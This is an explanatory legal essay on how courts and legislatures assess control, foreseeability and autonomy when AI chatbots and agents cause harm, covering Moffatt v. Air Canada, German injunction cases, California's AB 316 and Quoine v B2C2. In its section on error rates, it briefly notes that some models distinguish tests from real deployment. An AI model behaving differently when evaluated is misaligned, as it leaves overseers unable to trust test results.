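# How courts and tribunals characterize the controllability of AI systems

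## Control, foreseeability and autonomy as legal questions

When someone seeks compensation for loss caused by an AI system, a court or tribunal has to decide whether anyone must pay. Much of the argument concerns controllability, meaning how far a given party could have determined, limited or stopped what the system did. That party may be the developer (who builds the model or system), the deployer (who offers it to others) or the user (who operates or prompts it). One company can fill more than one of these roles.

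Control is closely related to foreseeability and autonomy. Foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of the kind that occurred. Autonomy is an AI system's capacity to produce outputs or take actions that no person specified in advance. Showing that a system acted autonomously does not establish that the defendant could not have foreseen or prevented the harm, partly because of how these systems work. Defendants have a motive to conflate the three concepts because they would like the court to draw that conclusion.

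### Why single outputs are hard to predict

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output. For example, a programmer instructs a payroll program to multiply hours by the hourly wage, and if the payslip is wrong, somebody can look for the faulty line. The models behind chatbots are made differently. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes such a model as a mathematical function made of a vast number of numerical weights arranged in successive matrices. A computer converts input text into numbers, multiplies them through the matrices and converts the result into a prediction of the next word.

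The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts a model's weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers choose the data, the objective and the later corrections, but they do not set the weights by hand. Nor do they write the sentence that a customer will eventually read, and they cannot work out from the weights what it will be. Most chatbots also pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

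A company can estimate how often its chatbot will be wrong, even though it cannot tell which customer will get a wrong answer. Suppose staff test the chatbot on 10,000 typical customer questions and find 200 wrong answers. The error rate is 2 per cent, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.3 of a percentage point either way. If 1,000 people use the chatbot tomorrow, the company should expect about twenty of them to get a wrong answer. The estimate is less reliable the less the test resembles real use. Bengio and colleagues report that systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in practice, and that some models now distinguish a test from real deployment. A measured rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

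AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, add to the difficulty. Developers build them by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. If the user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, the agent chooses the websites and the order of the steps, may bring in other AI systems, and pays. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only once a person relies on it, whereas an agent may already have made a mistaken payment. Small error rates also compound. If each of twenty steps independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time.

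In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) searched a legal database for the word "robot" in headnotes, the short summaries that lawyers attach to published decisions. He found that American judges had long used the word, mostly of people, to mean something that looks and acts human but has no discretion and cannot depart from its instructions. A trial judge must not be a robot, a witness whose testimony sounded robotic was not to be trusted, and a person under another's robotic control might escape blame. In a companion study, *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) drew nine case studies from half a century of decisions, including a dispute over whether a salvage team "possesses" a wreck that it visits only by unmanned submarine. He concluded that jurists' views of robots were poor and increasingly out of date.

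The evidence on metaphors is indirect, because a judge's figure of speech about a witness does not show how that judge would have weighed expert evidence about a machine. Both studies also predate today's chatbots, so their value is now historical. In the older view, every output was the programmer's doing, so control was complete. Defendants today are more likely to argue that the output was nobody's doing.

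### The steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the general claim for harm caused by carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements that an American claimant must prove: duty, breach, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. English courts follow much the same steps, and a judge normally decides all of them.

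The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. In the United States the judge decides this. In Colorado, the duty generally arises where there is a foreseeable and unreasonable risk to others, according to Colorado Lawyer (2026). Most state courts also consider foreseeability when deciding duty, though Abungu notes that Arizona and Wisconsin have moved it to later steps. Controllability matters to duty because a company that had no say in building, offering or running a system has not used it to do anything that could put others at risk. Duty also depends on the type of harm, which has little to do with control. American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so on Ramakrishnan's reading a careless developer may owe no duty to a consumer cheated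 by its malfunctioning sales agent.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable party would have done. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether there was a breach, weighing the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the precautions available. Controllability matters most directly here, because failing to take a precaution counts against a defendant only if the defendant could have taken it. Breach depends on the risk the conduct created. Abungu repeats legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both are equally negligent. Similarly, if a company is careless in releasing an untested chatbot, it is careless before the chatbot gives any particular wrong answer.

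To prove factual causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened anyway. With a trained model, this becomes a question of probability. If the missing precaution was a filter that catches 70 per cent of errors of the relevant type, it would probably have caught this one. If the filter catches only 30 per cent, it probably would not have, and the claim is likely to fail on the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", even though the defendant was careless.

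Proximate causation, or foreseeable harm, limits liability to injuries of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's death, disputed how broadly to describe that risk. A defendant may also argue that an intervening cause, a later act by a user or third party, broke the link between its conduct and the harm. The court will then ask who had control at that stage. Damage, the last element, depends on what the claimant lost, not on controllability.

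### Product liability

A claimant in a product liability case must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. American law recognises three kinds of defect, which *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes from the Restatement, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and liability for it is strict, meaning it does not depend on carelessness. Claims about defective design or inadequate warnings have moved back towards negligence, so the claimant must typically show that the maker had a reasonable alternative design or failed to warn adequately. Controllability matters to design claims because an alternative design counts only if someone could have built it. Ramakrishnan adds that no American state court has yet clearly settled whether software is a product.

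The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states implement it through their own laws. It provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A customer whose only loss is money from following a chatbot's bad advice therefore has to claim under another branch of law.

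The directive also defines control, which statutes rarely do. A manufacturer has control over a product if it supplies or authorises components, updates or modifications, or if it is merely able to supply software updates. The definition does not mention the ability to predict a single output. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect lies in software, or in the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, a court judges the product's safety as of the moment that control ended.

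### Four things "control" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot built on a model that the chain rents from a developer. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot answers yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. A day earlier, another customer typed the same question and got the correct answer.

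Nobody at the chain wrote or approved the incorrect sentence, and nobody could have known that it would appear that night. If control means determining a particular output, the chain did not have control over this one.

The chain did have power over the range of likely outputs. It wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, chose the documents it drew on, and could have sent every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The developer had shaped the range earlier by selecting training data and by fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Apart from the referral, these steps don't determine what a given customer will read, but each affects how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer.

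Stopping or correcting the system while it runs is a separate power. The chain kept conversation logs, and it could have added a filter to block answers that mention two medicines or taken the chatbot offline within minutes. If two customers had complained of similar answers the week before, a court would want to know why the chatbot was still running.

Finally, the chain decided to release the chatbot, a decision that a company controls even when it cannot predict or correct the system. It could have waited for better tests or limited the chatbot to questions about opening hours and deliveries.

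So the chain can truthfully plead that it could not control the sentence its chatbot produced, but it could control almost everything a negligence court would examine. The harder problem is that several parties share this control. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them, that deployers adapt the models and are often less technically capable, and that users understand the use best but may know nothing of the weaknesses. They warn that placing the whole burden on one party would make it responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a good argument for dividing responsibility, but it does little to excuse a deployer that ignored complaints it had received.

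### Telling the three notions apart

Harm can be foreseeable to a party that can no longer prevent it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can expect some people to use them to write fraudulent emails. It cannot recall or correct the copies once people have downloaded them. The developer had control when it trained the model and when it decided to publish the weights.

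An operator can also have control over a system without being able to foresee the harm. For example, a garden centre's chatbot might describe a new houseplant as safe for cats, months before chemists find a previously unknown toxin in the plant's leaves. The garden centre could have switched the chatbot off at any time, but it had no reason to.

An autonomous system can cause harm that is easy to foresee. An email filter sorts messages by patterns that no person wrote down, yet everyone who installs one knows that it will sometimes hide an important message. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, make a similar point about image generators, which are certain to produce a picture even though the particular picture is unpredictable. Serious accidents can also happen without autonomy. If a nurse's dosage spreadsheet multiplies where it should divide, the computer has done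 exactly what a person specified.

Legal scholars disagree about how much autonomy and opacity should help a defendant. Yavar Bathaee, as summarised by Abungu, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what the system's builders cannot. Abungu answers that opacity and independence result from choices by developers, who often prefer performance to interpretability, and that courts should therefore ease the foreseeability requirement for people injured by highly autonomous agents. This answer is stronger on independence than on opacity, because developers do decide which tools and permissions an agent gets. But as Abungu concedes in discussing interpretability research, nobody yet knows how to make a model of comparable ability whose workings people can follow, so the choice is whether an opaque model is fit for a given use.

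### How much weight a ruling carries

Rulings on AI come from courts and tribunals with very different levels of authority, and the press can give a confidently worded statement from a minor tribunal more attention than its authority warrants.

| Source | What it settles | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Appellate judgment | Whether the court below got the law right | The parties, and lower courts in the same jurisdiction |
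| Trial verdict | What happened in one dispute, and who pays | The parties, unless an appeal overturns it |
| Pleading-stage ruling | Whether a claim may proceed if the alleged facts are true | The parties, for that stage of the case |
| Small-claims tribunal decision | A dispute over a modest sum, often argued without lawyers | The parties |
| Regulator's decision | Whether a company broke the rules that the regulator enforces | The company concerned, subject to review by a court |
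| Expert statement | Nothing; it is an opinion on how the law would apply | Nobody |

Judges may borrow reasoning that does not bind them. Because juries seldom give reasons, a careful decision by a trial judge can matter more in practice than a large jury verdict. In France or Germany, even the highest courts' judgments do not formally bind as English or American precedent does, though lower courts usually follow them.

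Pleading-stage rulings need the most care, because American AI litigation has produced so many of them. In the 2025 *Garcia* order, for example, the judge let the claims proceed on the facts alleged. The parties then agreed to settle, and no court found that the chatbot caused the death. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the much-quoted decision on an airline chatbot's wrong answer, came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts. The least authoritative sources are documents such as the draft statement on liability for AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, put out for consultation in January 2026. An English judge may find it persuasive but is not bound by it.

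## Whether an AI system is an actor separate from its operator

Attribution means treating what an AI system says or does as the statement or act of a person or company. A court has to decide whether to attribute a chatbot's statement to the company before it asks whether the company was careless about what the chatbot said. Attribution is seldom difficult with simpler machines. For example, the price on a supermarket's shelf label is the supermarket's statement even though a printer produced it.

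A company that uses a trained model can argue, as the supermarket cannot, that it did not make a statement because the AI system produced it and nobody at the company chose or saw it. The factual premises are often true, because developers do not write a model's sentences and deployers rarely read them before the customer does. But the argument also assumes that a company makes only those statements that one of its people chose, and the law does not generally treat machines that way. When a car park's ticket machine sells a ticket at night, the operator makes a contract with the driver even if all its staff are asleep.

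Some versions of the argument go further and attribute the statement to the AI system as a separate actor. That would leave the injured person with nobody to sue, because an AI system has no legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, owe duties and appear as a party in court.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on the argument is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a bereavement fare. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought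 two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied well within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. The famous claim about a separate legal entity is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes it to the airline, as does a press report quoted in *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators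 from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The airline's recorded argument was weaker than the paraphrase. Employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work, so the argument would probably have failed even if a human clerk had typed the reply.

Rivers held that the chatbot, though interactive, was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. He therefore did not need to ask whether anyone had chosen the chatbot's words. On that reasoning, saying that the chatbot produced the statement only identifies which part of the website it came from.

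Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so attributing the statement to the airline was not enough to establish liability. Moffatt also had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that the airline owed a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was a consumer. That duty required the airline to take reasonable care that its representations were accurate and not misleading, and Rivers found that it had not done so.

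His reasons for that last finding are thin. Air Canada had pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Moffatt should not have relied on the chatbot, but it doesn't establish how much testing or monitoring would have been enough. The airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, suggests that it might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and expects later cases to depend on such evidence.

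The two flights would have cost C$979.48 with the bereavement fare, so the tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among private-law academics, explains that this tribunal generally does not allow parties to appear through lawyers. Another participant, Steve Hedley, called the problem "rather superficially analyzed". The case also may not have involved AI. Sookman relays a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that the chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, a person probably wrote the incorrect answer, and the tribunal did not have to consider the harder case of an answer that no person wrote. Rivers's reasoning would cover that case too, since he attached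 no importance to the technology.

### German cases on publishing and adopting

German courts have heard that harder case several times. The claimants mainly sought injunctions, which are orders to stop making a statement and which don't require proof of fault under German law. The courts could therefore decide whose statement it was without deciding whether anyone had been careless.

In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group, with a note that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and obtained a temporary injunction against xAI, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. In two sentences on attribution, the Hamburg Regional Court held in its order, LG Hamburg (2025),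 that xAI was responsible for the AI-written statements because it operated the account, and that it had in any case adopted them as its own by presenting them there.

Control mattered to this reasoning only in that xAI ran the account. The court did not ask whether xAI could have predicted, prevented or corrected the post. It accepted that an AI system had written the words and held that this made no difference. It also rejected the idea that readers would discount them for that reason, since Grok's output described its statements as based on facts. The order is weak authority, however, because the court issued it without an oral hearing, xAI offered nothing to show that the claim about Campact was true, and the published copy lists the order's finality as unknown.

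Google had a better argument, because a search engine mostly displays other people's words. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the generated summary Google shows with its search results. The summary began with "yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and had not adopted it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act on a linked page only after learning of an obvious violation.

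The Munich Regional Court nevertheless granted most of an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. The court held that the overview counted as Google's own statement because it put the results into its own words, arranged them under its own headings and ended with advice (LG München I, 2026). Some of the overview's claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google had influence over the service and its algorithms.

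The court relied mainly on the fact that Google had published the summary, with Google's control as a supporting reason. Google could not easily have investigated the truth of every website in its index, but the court held that it could have compared its own summary with the pages on which the summary was based. The court left open whether a duty to make that comparison might arise only after a complaint, because the publisher and its subsidiary had complained in February and Google still had not checked. It also noted that if Google were not liable, in many cases nobody would be, because the companies could not sue the linked websites for an allegation those websites had never made.

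Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is still responsible for an error that listeners could have discovered, and that a summary users must always check would be much less useful. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final.

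Within days, Berlin Regional Court II took a different view. On 1 June 2026 it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It reasoned that users understand the summaries to come from other websites and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The court therefore treated the websites as the source of the content, which differs from arguing that the AI system is a separate actor. Its reasoning works best for summaries that repeat their sources accurately and is much harder to apply to the Munich allegations, which had no source. The legal claims also differed, so an appeal court could uphold both results. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because attributing every answer to the provider could encourage it to suppress too much. That is a reasonable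 concern about a general rule, but the Munich order prohibits only specific allegations about two companies.

### The Hamm court and power to steer

In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a more senior court, gave the fullest answer to the argument from autonomy. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, neither of whom has a specialist qualification. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. It replied to a follow-up question that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist in Germany.

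A consumer association sued Aesthetify under the law against misleading commercial practices. Aesthetify argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate actor. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and that no human steered or decided its individual answers. It added that an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own, accurate texts, and that nobody could tell whether the error came from the question, the training data or a missing safeguard.

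The Hamm court was willing to assume that no person had decided on the chatbot's particular answers. It held that the company had still decided to use this chatbot, in this configuration, to talk to potential patients. German law already treated automated acts as those of the business behind them, and the Federal Court of Justice had applied this in 2021 to software that assembled contracts from customers' replies. The Hamm court acknowledged that the contract software drew on passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but in both cases the software handled the individual request without human involvement.

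Unlike the Hamburg court, the Hamm court relied heavily on control. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then had the system changed to reply neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress the word in answers. The judges took this as proof that the company had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, and regarded the chatbot as a technical means of communication that the company had enough power to steer.

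The court found that the company had control over the range of likely answers and could stop and correct the system. It did not find that anyone could have determined the exact sentence in advance. A repair made after a complaint is imperfect evidence of what a company could have done before it, because the company learns from the complaint which words to block. The court addressed this in an alternative line of reasoning. It reasoned that patients considering cosmetic treatment were obviously likely to ask about qualifications, and that a careful business should have realised the chatbot might invent an answer. Since the repair was easy, the company could reasonably have made it before launch.

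The court did not need that alternative to reach its result. Aesthetify had argued that a business must guard against unlawful acts by third parties only where it can foresee them. The court answered that the chatbot was not a third party, so the company itself had made the misleading statements and foreseeability did not matter. The judges left open whether a company would also be liable for a false statement that a user had provoked with a leading question.

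The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of the order, so if a careful filter failed again, the company could still argue that it was not at fault. The law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed, which does not mean that the company appealed.

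DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads Hamm and *Moffatt* as a sign that courts are effectively making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. This is roughly right for injunctions in Germany but goes too far for compensation, because the Hamm court awarded no damages and the Canadian tribunal had to find carelessness, though it did so on little evidence.

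### California's ban on the defence

California's legislature addressed this question before the state's courts had settled it. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the signing of Krell's bill, AB 316, in October 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legislative history in *California § 1714.46* (California Legislature, 2025). It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, and it bars the defendant from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

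The same section leaves every other affirmative defence available, among which it lists evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also allows evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, which a court uses to divide responsibility.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a bill analysis, illustrates which defenses AB 316 bars and which it allows, using a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company does not properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue in its defense that the AI decided to accelerate. It could still try to prove that the accident would have happened even with proper testing, or that no reasonable developer would have anticipated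 such a closure. It could also argue that the carmaker shares the blame for leaving out a manual override.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The enacted text answers most of this objection. The pedestrian must still show that the company's design or testing was at fault, and the company may still point to a user's mistakes. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also raised a narrower concern that judges might exclude any evidence about how the AI system behaved. The clauses preserving evidence make that unlikely, but permitted uses of such evidence are still not easy to separate from forbidden ones. If an engineer testifies that the car's behaviour was unprecedented, the developer's lawyer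 may use that testimony to show that the developer could not have foreseen the accident, but not to argue that the AI was an independent cause. In a jury trial, the judge will probably have to explain the difference in the instructions.

The act probably changes few outcomes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and cited *Moffatt* as its example of an attempt. The Assembly's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" and notes that AI defendants had instead relied on free speech, on the federal immunity for internet platforms, or on the claimant's failure to prove negligence or a defect. The act mainly helps claimants by saving them time. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of the bill, argued that courts had taken 25 years to settle that ordinary product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace.

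### Employees, agents and tools

Schneier, a security technologist, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is responsible for their inaccuracies, and if it could avoid that responsibility by using AI, it would have a reason to replace the writers. This argument about incentives is hard to fault, but it does not show that the existing rules about employees apply to software.

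Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It requires two legal persons, an employee who breaches a duty owed to someone and an employer who is held liable for that breach. An AI system cannot owe a duty, so it cannot commit a breach for which the company using it could be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement likewise starts from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law.

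The legal concept of an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, is also hard to apply to AI systems, because an agent normally agrees to act and owes duties in return. "AI agent" is an engineering term and does not make a system an agent in law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applicants, the employers' alleged agent is the software company rather than the software. Not all courts treat a chatbot's promise like a salesperson's. A court in Hangzhou, China, declined to hold a developer to its chatbot's offer of compensation.

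Older cases held the company responsible by treating the computer as a tool. Sookman cites a British Columbia judgment that adopted his textbook's view that an electronic agent has no independent volition, so the person who uses it is ordinarily responsible for the results. He also cites a 1972 American appeal in which the insurer State Farm had to honour a policy renewal issued by its computer, because a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers give it. The result in these cases applies to trained models more readily than the reasoning does, because the judges found the company's intention in the program, and nobody programs a chatbot's individual sentences. The Hamm court's reasoning fits trained models better because it rests on the decision to deploy the system and the power to steer it.

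Who bears the loss can depend on whether a court treats the AI system as a tool or as something like an employee. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage when it does not. The insurer tested the chatbot thoroughly and corrected every error it found. If a clerk had carelessly given the same answer, the insurer would normally have to pay, however well it had trained the clerk. If the chatbot is a tool, a court deciding a negligence claim looks only at the insurer's own care, and the customer may lose. The insurer would then benefit from replacing the clerk with a chatbot, which is the outcome Schneier wants to prevent.

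Some scholars would close this gap by extending vicarious liability. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable for the technology as it would be for the helpers. A court would ask whether the machine had performed as well as the law expects of a person. Once machines outperform people at the task, the court would compare the machine with other available technology. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) also starts from the employer's position and argues for strict liability.

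The Expert Group's test would make the insurer pay, since a competent clerk would have read the policy. The test is harder to apply where no human did the job before, as with summaries written in seconds for millions of searches. It also makes companies pay for some errors that reasonable care could not have prevented, and it leaves open which company counts as the employer. Aesthetify's contractor had built and configured the chatbot. The Hamm court could hold Aesthetify responsible for the contractor's work because German unfair competition law has an express rule for this, but many claims for damages have no such rule.

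A more radical proposal would give AI systems legal personality. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, warns against developments that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its consequences. Legal personality would have that effect if the system could be sued but owned nothing. It would help an injured person only if the system had assets or insurance, and a legislature that can require insurance for the system can require it of the operator instead.

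## Whose knowledge and intention count

Attributing an act to a company does not establish what the company knew or intended, and some legal rules depend on that. Fraud generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Most serious crimes require intention or knowledge. In defamation, the parties in *Walters v. OpenAI* disputed fault, and a claimant suing Google has alleged that the company had actual knowledge of the problem.

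A company has no mind, so courts normally treat it as knowing what certain of its people knew. This works badly when software acts and no person learns of the particular act until afterwards. If a court concluded that nobody knew, companies could escape rules that depend on knowledge by automating. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the leading case, most of the judges considered what the programmer had known. The dissenting judge asked what a trader would have known if one had been watching.

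### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades, which keep it supplied with offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The list of open orders emptied over the next six days.

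B2C2 also traded on the exchange, using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had realised there might sometimes be too few orders, so he programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two other customers had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April the shortage of orders led Quoine's system to calculate that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

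Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Its own terms described a filled order as irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a narrow exception to the rule that bad bargains are binding. At common law in Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

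At common law the mistake must concern a term of the contract, not just the background to it. The court relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. The trainer could escape the contract only if the seller knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats. It was not enough for the seller to know that the trainer believed the oats were old.

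### The majority looks to the programmer

Four of the five judges rejected the defence and held that the two programs had made binding contracts, even though no person knew of the contracts at the time. The common law defence failed because the customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term. The majority left open whether equity also required a mistake about a term, so it went on to consider what B2C2 had known.

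The court looked to Boonen's knowledge because B2C2's software was deterministic. It defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. One can therefore trace the software's 10 bitcoin figure to the person who chose it. The trial judge had contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. He thought the relevant knowledge for a blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it, while for trading software it is that of the programmer, who did the relevant work earlier.

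Boonen wrote the code long before anyone made a mistake, which creates a problem of timing. The academics Low and Mik criticized the approach, comparing it to expecting a programmer to be Nostradamus. They also recognized that if only knowledge at the time of the trade counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune. The majority answered that a programmer need only have known of the type of mistake, and that knowledge acquired at any time up to the time the contract was made counts. If Boonen had heard on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left the software running to profit from the failure, the court would have taken that into account.

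The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that no one would accept the fallback price except by mistake, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. The evidence favoured him. He had cut the fallback from a "very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons. His main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and did not know about the password problem. The trial judge found the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

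### Lord Mance looks to the watching trader

Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, agreed with the majority that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He found the answer in the key document, an email Boonen sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what B2C2 knew when the contracts were made, and took it as a sign that Boonen had not planned for such an event. Lord Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that traders who used them had agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

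The majority thought it artificial to imagine people reviewing trades that both sides had chosen to make without review. The parties could have bargained for a right to check unusual trades but had not. Lord Mance thought it more artificial to judge a trade made in April 2017 by what a programmer had believed in June 2016.

Lord Mance's result is fairer on these facts, but the facts are extreme. A price 250 times too high is obviously an error, whereas a price 40 per cent too high might reflect an error or a sudden shortage. Automated trading also makes mistakes harder to undo. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance noted that nobody had argued that these resales were an obstacle to undoing the trades, but a better-prepared defendant probably would.

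The majority's judgment binds Singapore's lower courts and is only persuasive elsewhere.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but the judges did not need to address that point to decide the appeal. A later article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, asks whose mental state is relevant when a non-deterministic AI system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

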